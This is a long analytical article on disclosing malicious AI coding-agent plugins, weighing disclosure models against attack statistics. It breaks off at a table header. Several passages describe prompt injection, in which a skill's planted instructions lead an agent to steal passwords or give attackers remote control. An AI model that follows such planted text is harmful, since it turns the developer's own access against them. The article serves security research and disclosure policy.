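# Does Publishing Details of Malware in AI Coding-Agent Plugins Lead to Copycat Attacks?

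## Agent plugins, their malware, and the ways to publish a finding

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine or on a build server, where a team assembles and tests its software. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. Developers extend these agents with plugins that other people write and share on public sites, and some of those plugins are malware. Security researchers who find one, or who find a flaw in an agent that a plugin could exploit, have to decide how much to tell the public. Details help developers protect themselves and put pressure on vendors, but attackers can read them too. The evidence on how often attackers copy what researchers publish is hard to interpret without knowing what plugins can do, what kinds of things researchers find, and the different ways they can publish their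 findings.

### What a plugin adds and what it can reach

An agent plugin is any third-party add-on that a coding agent loads. It can be a set of written instructions, an extension for the code editor, or a tool server, which is a program that connects the agent to an outside service such as a database. Anthropic uses "plugin" more narrowly, for a package that can hold several of these. Developers get plugins from public registries such as ClawHub, which hosts add-ons for agents, or npm, which hosts JavaScript packages. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, anyone can host plugins and set up a marketplace for them.

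A skill is a plugin made of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill, stored as a folder, that helps Claude fill out PDF forms. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble filling out forms in them. When the agent starts, it loads only the skill's name and a short description. If the user asks for help with a PDF, the agent opens the main instruction file, which points to a second file about forms. The agent can also run a ready-made script that lists the form's fields.

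A malicious version could look the same from outside and still fill out forms correctly. Its script would have an extra step that collects passwords and sends them away, or its instructions would have an extra passage telling the agent to do so. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe a real skill that presented itself as a calculator and gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It was one of 157 malicious skills they confirmed among 98,380 in two registries. They called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful and its design pointed to intent, since many honest skills are merely careless. A skill that handles passwords carelessly harms nobody by itself, though an attacker may later exploit it.

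A malicious plugin can do great harm because it runs with the developer's permissions. An operating system normally gives a program the access of the person who started it, so when a developer's agent starts a plugin's script, the script can open whatever the developer can open. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins can run arbitrary code "with your user privileges" and that the company cannot verify that they work as intended. A programmer's access can include GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, the right to publish packages, and access to internal code and production data, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026).

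Written instructions can give an attacker access to the same things without a script. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other people's text that it reads. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which means planting text that the model will follow as instructions. The agent then uses its own legitimate access on the attacker's behalf.

The risks depend on how a skill is distributed and run, not on the skill format itself. Pluto Security, a security vendor, points out that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges in Claude Code. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) describes a marketplace with no central vetting, no code signing and no isolation while a plugin runs. A skill can also reach developers without a registry, inside a code repository they download for some other reason.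 The agent will load it once they mark the folder as trusted.

### Four kinds of finding

Researchers' findings in this area differ mainly in who can do something about them.

Some security flaws in agent plugin systems are fixable bugs. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. A marketplace can tie a plugin to a specific version that somebody has reviewed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the four agents never checked that the code they fetched was that version. Only the vendors can fix a bug like this, and developers then have to install the update.

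A design weakness is a behavior that the vendor intends and does not plan to change. Datadog Security Labs described a close example, a Claude Code feature that lets a skill gather live information for the agent and that a malicious skill can abuse. The feature works as documented, so there is no error to correct. Vendors do sometimes change their minds about such behavior, and publicity is one of the few ways to make them. Until they do, users have to protect themselves. They can read skills before loading them and, in this case, turn the feature off for a whole organization.

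In a live malware campaign, attackers are already using the plugin against people who never agreed to a test. AIR Security reported one in November 2026 under the name TrojanPony. Since July, somebody had been publishing fake "improved" copies of popular skills that installed a password-stealing program on Windows. The agent's vendor has little to patch. Registries and code-hosting sites can remove the plugin, but copies can remain, and developers who installed it have to clean their machines and change their passwords. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware after the original account was gone, including 413 forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of one another's repositories. Registries cannot reach every copy, so somebody has to warn developers directly,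 which is hard to do without naming the plugins in public.

Finally, general techniques such as prompt injection work against many products because the products share some property. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, faced the same problem of whom to tell with an older kind of AI system. It had published a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, because an attacker can fool any of them with specially made inputs. According to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the inventors of the algorithm had not deployed it in anybody's product, and nobody had a list of the developers who had. Nobody can issue a fix for a general technique against coding agents, although model developers can train models to resist it, registries can scan for it, and programmers can limit what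 their agents may do.

A discovery can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, when a malware campaign relies on an unpatched bug, a public warning about the malware also reveals the bug.

### Ways of publishing

Most of the vocabulary for disclosure comes from the handling of fixable bugs. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The period of silence before publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* avoids the older name for this practice, "responsible disclosure", because the word "responsible" turns the discussion toward who is good and who is bad. In full disclosure, the finder publishes all the technical details at once, whether or not a fix exists. People who favor it argue that users deserve to know what is wrong with their products and can then demand action.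 CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* adds that full details let other researchers reproduce and confirm the flaw, which a vaguer report may not allow.

Full disclosure determines both when a finding is published and how much detail it includes, since the finder holds nothing back and typically includes a working demonstration of the attack. Coordinated disclosure determines only who learns of the flaw first and when. After a ninety-day embargo, a researcher can publish everything or just a brief warning without the details. The amount of detail matters at least as much as the timing for whether attackers copy the malware, so it helps to grade disclosures by how much they reveal. The examples in this table all involve an imaginary agent that installs plugin updates without checking who made them.

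| Level of detail | What the finder publishes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare announcement | That a problem exists | "We have found a serious flaw in this agent. A fix is on its way." |
| Advisory | Who is affected and what to do | "Versions before 2.4 are affected. Update, or turn off automatic plugin updates." |
| Description of the technique | How the attack works, in words | An article explaining which check is missing and how an outsider could supply a false update |
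| Proof of concept | A working demonstration, usually harmless | A false update that only creates a text file reading "this worked" |
| Complete malware | The whole attack, ready for use | The source code of a false update that steals passwords and sends them to its author |

For a live campaign, the advisory lists plugin names and traces that users can look for on their own machines. A proof of concept is mostly unnecessary because the attack already works, and "complete malware" means the captured plugin itself. Liu and colleagues released their 157 confirmed malicious skills but not the 4,287 suspicious candidates they had picked them from, partly because distributing the candidates widely would have added to the risk of spreading malware.

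Publishing less is not always safer. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* argues that a disclosure is meant to make somebody act, and that it fails if it gives too little detail for that. When vendors fix a flaw silently, far fewer users install the fix. So a bare announcement can leave developers exposed while alerting attackers that there is something to look for. The amount of detail needed depends on the reader. A developer can usually act on an advisory, while somebody who builds a malware scanner may need the sample.

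Much of security defense also depends on CVE numbers, public identifiers that each refer to one specific vulnerability. Scanning tools and vulnerability databases use them to tell organizations what to patch. A flaw can get a number before any fix exists. Malware generally can't get one, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) bar general-purpose malicious code from counting as a vulnerability, although a legitimate product that an attacker has tampered with may count. Well-documented and widely known default settings may also be excluded, which leaves many design weaknesses without a number. Statistics based on CVE numbers therefore mostly cover bugs and reveal little about malicious plugins.

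### Recognizing a copycat attack

In a copycat attack, someone other than the originator reuses published material. Finding such an attack does not by itself show that the publication did harm. Showing harm requires an estimate of uplift, which is how much the publication added to the attacker's ability. The effect of a publication is the number of attacks that happened minus the number that would have happened if the researcher had not published. Nobody can observe the second number. The effect is negative if the warning stopped more attacks than it inspired.

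An attacker can copy published malware without getting any uplift from it, or get uplift without copying. One attacker may paste in a published script to save an afternoon, despite being able to write it themselves. Another may get the whole idea from an article but write all the code from scratch. The first case is more likely with skills than with most malware. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that an attacker can write a malicious skill entirely in ordinary language, without deep technical knowledge. A skill is also a folder of mostly readable files, so anyone who downloads a malicious one from a registry already has most of what a researcher could publish about it. However, the low technical barrier also means that more people can use a published example.

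The best evidence of copying is shared code, especially if it includes something useless that two people are unlikely to write independently, such as a misspelled name or a leftover comment. Shared distinctive wording or the same unusual sequence of steps is weaker evidence. Investigators also need to show that the attacker had access to the source before the attack. An attack that came before the publication cannot be a copy of it.

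Malicious plugins can share code even if no attacker copied it from a published report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found more than 40 malicious skills that followed one pattern, and traced them to a single party that was generating them with a program. The 413 forks in the TrojanPony case are also exact copies, but some of the people who made them may not have known they were copying malware. When a researcher publishes malware found in the wild, a later attacker could have taken the code from the original plugin without seeing the report. Showing that the attacker copied from the report requires a detail that appeared only there, such as a variable name the researcher invented. Proofs of concept are easier to trace because the researcher wrote them from scratch.

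Timing alone does little to prove that a report caused attacks, even when they begin just weeks later. Different people often find the same thing independently at about the same time. CERT/CC sometimes receives several reports of similar flaws at once for this reason, and its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report of a flaw already under embargo among its standard problems. If two honest researchers can find a flaw within one embargo, an attacker can find it too. Publication also changes what people look for. Once a scanner can recognize an attack, it finds older cases that nobody had noticed, so the number of known cases rises after the report even if attackers did nothing new.

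The growth in skills also makes it hard to tell whether publishing details leads to copycat attacks. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the total number of skills and the number of confirmed malicious ones both accelerated over the same three months. Almost any article on skill security from that period would therefore have come just before a rise in malicious skills, whatever it contained. The timing of the first known campaign is similarly weak evidence. Researchers had shown that attacks through skills were possible in theory before the group OpenSourceMalware documented the first coordinated campaign of real ones in February 2026. Because Anthropic had only introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, the demonstration and the campaign were bound to fall within a few months of each other, whether or not the attackers had read the research.

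## Theory: when publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a finding can make attacks more likely, but it can also lead more people to protect themselves. Users end up safer only if the second effect is larger. Lawyers and economists have built several models of the decision to publish, and a short calculation shows what a researcher would need to estimate.

Let q be the chance that somebody turns the attack on a typical user over some period, such as the next year. Let d be the share of users on whom it would fail, because they have installed a fix, removed the plugin or changed a setting. If every successful attack does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to q(1 − d). Writing 0 for the case in which the researcher stays silent and 1 for the case in which they publish, publication lowers expected harm when

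q₁(1 − d₁) < q₀(1 − d₀)

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from a real case.

| What happens | Chance of attack (q) | Share protected (d) | Expected harm, q(1 − d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher publishes nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The researcher publishes everything, and most users respond | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The researcher publishes everything, and fewer users respond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
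| The researcher publishes only an advisory | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Publishing everything makes attacks two and a half times as likely here. Harm still falls if 70% of users end up protected, but it rises if only 50% do, with a break-even point of 64%. The advisory leads to the least harm, so publishing full details can be better than silence but worse than a short warning.

### Attackers who can try again

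Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy counselor, started from the contradiction between the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning "loose lips sink ships." His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. In what he called the open-source case, attackers learn little and defenders gain a lot, so disclosure is better. In the military case, attackers learn a lot and defenders gain little, so secrecy is better. Both sides gain when agencies share intelligence that could also leak to an enemy. Neither gains much from information that is already public.

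The open-source argument for disclosure depends on three assumptions: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defenses, and spreads those defenses to other people. Swire thought that at least one of these assumptions is often false, and that secrecy is therefore useful more often than open-source advocates admit.

Swire also explained why secrecy tends to be less useful in computing than in war. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but once he has told his friends where it is, they walk around it. Secrecy becomes less useful when attackers can easily try again and share what they learn. Mass-market software and coding agents allow both. An attacker can install a coding agent at home and experiment until something works, so a vendor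 protects users less by hiding a weakness than an army protects itself by hiding a minefield.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from CITP, a Princeton technology-policy center, argues that secrecy makes more sense where probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. Swire's example was surveillance, since a burglar can rob a house twice without noticing the hidden camera. Similarly, a researcher tracking a malware campaign may have good reason to name the malicious plugins at once but keep the detection method secret.

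A simple choice between openness and secrecy leaves out partial disclosure. Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on a complaint from a reader, David Byrden, that it is an oversimplification to assume disclosure covers every detail. Byrden wrote that proponents of disclosure do not ask for that.

### Deadlines and threats

With a fixable bug, d depends largely on how soon the vendor produces a fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, who sets the length of the embargo, and a vendor who responds. The vendor pays for the fix while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks, so it has too little reason to hurry. In an earlier version of the model, the vendor always released its patch later than was best for society, and neither immediate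 disclosure nor permanent secrecy was the best policy. Immediate disclosure raises q before a fix can raise d, while permanent secrecy removes the pressure on the vendor to produce a fix.

The deadline also affects how good the fix is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left the flaw at least partly in place. Users who install such a fix count as protected in the vendor's statistics but not in the inequality.

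Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, looked at the finder instead of the vendor. They wanted to know whether somebody who means well could still choose full disclosure. In their model, honest users and attackers come across the same bug at random. An honest finder always tells the vendor, who issues a fix only if the expected damage to its reputation exceeds the cost. The finder then has two options:

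- **Publish.** After some delay, every attacker uses the information. The mass attack forces the vendor to release a fix immediately, and the game ends.
- **Keep quiet.** Nothing happens until somebody else finds the bug. If that person is an attacker, secret attacks begin, and they multiply as more attackers make the same discovery.

Attackers never publish, because publicity would put an end to their attacks.

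Suppose there are W honest users and B attackers, and each attack costs its victim C. A finder who publishes expects to lose εBC/W, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the delay before the mass attack gets longer. Keeping quiet exposes the finder to secret attacks and to the chance that a later finder publishes anyway. When some finders publish and others don't, the two options must cost the same, and the share who publish is

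α = 1/(ε(1 − δ)W) − (1 − δ)(W + B)/(δW)

δ is the weight given today to a loss one period from now, where a period is the expected time between two discoveries of the bug. If the formula gives 1 or more, all finders publish, and if it gives 0 or less, none do. With 2,000 people, 100 of them attackers, a δ of 0.99 and no delay before the mass attack, about 4% of finders publish.

In the model, full disclosure can be a rational choice for people who only want to limit the damage. It becomes more common when there are more attackers and when bugs are easier to rediscover. All honest users in the model are alike, so whatever is best for the finder is best for everyone, and a ban on full disclosure would increase total losses. Finders are less inclined to publish when vendors promise to issue fixes within a fixed time, so the authors favor short grace periods. The later version, Nizovtsev and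 Thursby's *To Disclose or Not?*, adds that users do better still when they can develop fixes themselves without too much effort. This is encouraging for skills, since developers can edit them.

The working paper's explanation of how the level of detail affects publication doesn't match its formula. According to the text, publishing more details lets attackers start sooner, which makes finders more willing to publish. But in the formula, a shorter delay raises ε, which lowers α. In the example above, a delay long enough to halve ε would raise the share of finders who publish from about 4% to about 9%. The formula therefore suggests that finders should be more willing to publish when they can leave out the details attackers need most.

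The model's weakest assumption is that a mass attack immediately produces a fix that reaches everybody at once, so that d in effect jumps to 1. *SoK* cites evidence that companies can need over half a year to get a client-software patch onto 90% of their computers. If a criminal wrote the plugin, there is also no vendor that could be embarrassed into fixing it.

### Why software favors the defense

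Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked why people who find software flaws publish so freely when nuclear engineers and some biologists do not. In their framework, what attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. What defenders gain depends on the same factors, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute to everyone who needs it.

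Software does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

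Publication makes the most difference to attackers of middling ability, who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on how much detail is published. A new idea mostly helps capable attackers who had not thought of it, while working code also helps those with hardly any technical ability. This difference may be smaller for agent skills. If an attacker can write a malicious skill in ordinary language, a clear description of the technique could be nearly as useful to them as a finished sample.

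The paper warns against applying the practices of software security to AI research in general. Much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Malicious agent plugins involve both kinds of problem, since they are software but also exploit the trust developers place in one another's work.

### Applying the terms to the four kinds of finding

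A fixable bug is the closest match to these models. When vendors can ship an update, as with the Plugin4Shell flaw, an embargo keeps q low until d can rise. How far d then rises depends on the people who install updates. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repair work as a queue. If reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, staff also get worse at picking out the urgent ones, and finding more flaws doesn't by itself make the company safer.

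A design weakness is more like the master key. No patch is coming, so d rises only if users change their own settings. An embargo achieves little once the vendor has declined to act. Publishing makes sense if the workaround is easy or if publicity is likely to change the vendor's mind. Otherwise, publication may raise q and leave d roughly unchanged.

In a live campaign, q₀ is already high because somebody is attacking. A registry can remove a malicious plugin within hours, before anyone publishes details, which protects everyone who has not installed it yet. An advisory warns people who already have the plugin and gives other attackers little they can use. Publishing the complete malware is harder to justify, since the scanner builders who need it can often get it privately.

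The effect of publishing general techniques varies more. Attackers and defenders already know about prompt injection, so it belongs in Swire's public domain, and another general article about it changes neither q nor d very much. Publishing a new variant that works reliably against many agents could be far more dangerous, because it might raise q for every product at once while each vendor has to find its own defense.

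### Attackers who find it themselves

Staying silent protects users less if attackers would have discovered the flaw anyway. If q₀ in the table were 0.40 instead of 0.20, expected harm without publication would be 0.36. Publishing everything would then reduce expected harm if more than 28% of users ended up protected, down from 64%. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which analyzes a game between vendors, users and a hacker, similarly shows that disclosure can be the best policy only when it costs the hacker little to search for unknown flaws.

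*SoK* notes that the usual 90-day embargo assumes discoveries are rare. AI has made that assumption doubtful. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 discussion among open-source maintainers, one participant described two people running the same tool on the same code. The maintainers get a duplicate report if the second person is honest, but otherwise attacks begin while they are still keeping the flaw secret. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were already submitting the same flaws within the embargo period. According to Bagnall (2026), maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

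In controlled tests, AI models have had mixed success at rediscovering known flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the source files containing flaws that other AI systems had found. Across all runs, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, but no single run did. Four passes found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass, and combining different models found still more. Models did worse in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which used six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 one and Kimi K2 none. Stronger models have come out since that test in May. But both tests identified the relevant file for the models, and an attacker would usually have to work that out.

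Duplicate reports show that an attacker could find a flaw, but they don't show that one has. Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A government's hackers may not need the publication, but many less skilled people might. If defenders would also have found the problem themselves, publishing adds less to d.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a researcher may as well publish because somebody else soon will. They point out that everyone in a field could use the same excuse, and suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make.

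Bagnall still saw a reason to coordinate fixes, though not to keep flaws secret, because AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. This raises q₁ in the inequality, while independent discovery raises q₀. AI can therefore strengthen both the case for publishing and the case for holding back.

### Estimating the chances

Nobody knows q or d when deciding whether to publish. Swire's model avoids this problem by ranking its variables as high or low instead of assigning them numbers. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an admiring post on the Shostack + Friends blog, called the model "semi-mathematical" for this reason. But one of the variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack, and before any attack has happened, even ranking it as high or low is a guess.

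Later evidence can still narrow the range. The protected share is easier to measure than the chance of attack, since vendors can count updates and registries can count downloads of a plugin they have removed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports figures on attacks for the first half of 2026 from the security firm VulnCheck, which confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true rate is probably higher. The 0.50 in the table still looks far too high for an average published flaw, though it may not be too high for an easy attack on a popular agent.

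The inequality depends only on the ratio between the chance of attack with publication and the chance without it, so neither chance has to be known on its own. If publication doubles the chance of attack, it has to cut the share of exposed users by more than half to help defenders. Researchers can estimate such ratios by comparing flaws that were disclosed in different ways, and *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure speeds up the spread of attacks. However, a ratio measured on ordinary software bugs may not hold for malicious plugins, because no vendor can patch them.

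## Statistics on attacks after a vulnerability is disclosed

Researchers have counted attacks on ordinary software flaws before and after the flaws became public. Most found that attacks increase after disclosure or come sooner. The size of the increase depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose and what they counted as an attack.

### Attacks on decoy computers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one by searching network traffic for known attack patterns. The traffic came from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, and covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was either secret, published without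 a patch, or patched.

The estimated effect of publication is the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next, minus the change for flaws that were still secret. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. A patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added 0.25, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

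The 0.74 estimate is also uncertain. Nearly all of it comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and each of those three has a standard error of about 2, roughly as large as the effect. In the largest, attacks on published flaws rose only slightly, and most of the apparent effect came from a fall in attacks on secret ones. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In a second model, which controlled for lasting differences between flaws, publication added just 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a published flaw seemed to increase attacks. A third model, which also accounted for the time since publication and patching, again showed patches reducing attacks on known flaws. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that publication attracts attacks, but it leaves the effect of patches unclear.

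The timing of the first attack suggests that patches can help attackers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, so even a fix with no explanation reveals something about the flaw. Vendors may also be quickest to patch the flaws that attackers find most attractive, which could also explain the difference.

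Secrecy did not prevent attacks either. The honeypots recorded 153 cases in which attackers targeted a flaw during one of the periods, and the flaw was still secret in 37 of them.

### Full disclosure compared with limited disclosure

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) bears more directly on how to publish, because it compares flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws that the finder first reported privately to the vendor or security companies. Their data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems monitor a company's network for signs of an attack.

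The first attack tended to come sooner after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. But attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham argue that attackers abandon an attack when it stops working, so the earlier end suggests that full disclosure also gets defenses into place faster. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

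Their explanation is plausible, but the alerts record attempted attacks and don't directly show when firms protected themselves. Attackers could also have moved on because they had already broken into the firms that interested them.

The damage from a given number of attempted attacks also depends on how many firms are protected when they arrive. If 20% of firms are protected, 800 of 1,000 attempts succeed, compared with 200 if 80% are protected. Earlier attacks therefore do more damage unless firms are also protected earlier by about as much, and counting alerts can't show whether they were.

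Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target busy periods, when security staff must divide their attention. If so, the large number of flaws that AI is now finding could make full disclosure riskier than it was in their data.

### Attacks that had already begun

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that are not yet public, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. Bilge and Dumitras started with malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the download records to see when each file had first appeared. For 18 flaws, a malicious file was in circulation an average of 312 days before the flaw was disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

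The paper's abstract gives the increase as "up to 5 orders of magnitude", which is the top of a very wide range. Large ratios are easy to get when the starting number is small, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 computers before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras also changed measures, counting downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. They had no comparison group of flaws that remained secret, so some of the growth might have happened without disclosure.

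Even so, this is the closest the older studies come to measuring copycat attacks. The number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws rose 183- to 85,000-fold. Attackers often repackage one file many times to get past antivirus software, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole increase. They thought it more likely that other malware authors had reused working exploits. Those authors could have learned from a published report, the patch or a captured copy of the original malware, and the data don't show which.

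If attackers do copy in this way, disclosing a zero-day makes it less useful to the few people who already knew about it, but lets many less capable attackers use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

### Faster patches

Disclosure also affects how quickly vendors release patches. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied this by combining CERT/CC's records with those of SecurityFocus, another vulnerability database. They report that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and that vendors were faster with flaws CERT/CC had disclosed. In the version published in 2010, disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch coming out at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a vendor's chance of finishing a patch were the same every day, an effect of that size would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40.

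This benefit is large, but it isn't directly comparable to the increase in attacks. A patch protects only the users who install it, and the honeypot study counted attempted attacks without recording how many would have succeeded on a real machine. The patching study is strong evidence against permanent secrecy when a vendor is slow, but weaker evidence for publishing every detail, since a bare announcement or an advisory might pressure the vendor just as much.

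### A surge of disclosures in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large US firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could defend their own and open-source software. The firms were soon disclosing far more flaws than before, which gave attackers more known flaws to exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined whether attackers did so.

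He compared changes at 13 Glasswing firms with changes at firms without access over the same months. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The second was 26 large firms from other countries, which he followed only until May 2026 because some may have gained access in June. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120%, or around 36 more flaws per firm each month.

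Mosk distinguished two possible consequences of disclosure, public exploit code and exploitation in the wild. Public exploit code, which security researchers often publish, corresponds to the proof-of-concept level of detail. He used four collections of published exploits to date the exploit code, and two catalogs of flaws known to be under attack to date exploitation in the wild. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one catalog and VulnCheck keeps the other.

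The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code within three months rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large firms, roughly in line with disclosures. But the number that attackers exploited within three months did not change significantly. It was about 6.5 a month for all the Glasswing firms together, both before and after the launch.

The number of disclosed flaws rose while the number exploited stayed the same, so a smaller share came under attack. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Some of it is almost automatic, because companies often learn of a flaw when somebody attacks it, while an AI model reading code usually finds flaws that nobody was exploiting.

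Mosk attributes the gap between exploit code and attacks to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the flaws they expect to bring the highest return. If so, publishing twice as many proofs of concept would not necessarily lead to twice as many attacks. It also suggests that a single proof of concept could matter a great deal if the target is attractive enough.

Very few attacks in the study can help measure the effect of disclosure itself. Of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed after the launch, only five were first attacked in the 90 days after disclosure. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling in the total number of exploited flaws, but attackers were already using most of those flaws when the vendor published them. For attacks that began after publication, his standard error allows for anything from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. The study also tests the effect of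 giving firms an AI model, not the effect of the amount of detail published, which the firms did not vary.

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026), also show a low rate of attack on AI-discovered flaws. They include a separate count for Project Glasswing, whose more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. The relevant comparison is with the 126 entries, since attackers could not have learned from findings that were still private. That number is far below Mosk's estimate of roughly 470 additional disclosures a month, probably because VulnCheck counted only flaws it could trace to the program.

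Faster discovery did not seem to slow down repairs. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing firms were taking longer to fix flaws reported to them by an outside program, the Zero Day Initiative. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, and many of the model's findings were still pending.

### How soon attacks begin

In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Warnings that attackers now exploit new flaws within hours can also be right, because they describe a different set of flaws.

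VulnCheck's median includes only flaws that attackers did exploit. Joos writes that half of all flaws come under attack within 80 days, but this can only mean half of the exploited ones, since the overall rate of exploitation is around 1.3%. Out of 1,000 newly published flaws, attackers would therefore probably exploit about 13: about three on or before the day of disclosure, another three or four within 80 days, and the rest later. Some attacks do come within hours, but these are the fastest cases. Some claims about speed also concern how quickly an AI model can write a working exploit in a laboratory rather than attacks on real victims.

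Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, found a much longer median in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. They collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. When that evidence came after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days. The delay was within about 28 days for a quarter of these flaws and more than three and a half years for another quarter.

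Most of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's dates show when a flaw was added to a catalog, which may be long after the first attack. CISA's catalog, for example, started with 287 flaws in November 2021. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy left out days when a catalog added a large batch, but they could not correct for ordinary delays, so the 298 days are better read as the time until somebody recorded an attack.

The study also shows how easily proofs of concept can be mistaken for attacks in this kind of data. In a first version of the analysis, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were dates when someone had published exploit code. Correcting this error cut the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86.

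The table compares these figures with others from Mosk and with one that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite from the security firm Mandiant. All the figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited.

| Source | Exploited flaws included | Time to exploitation |
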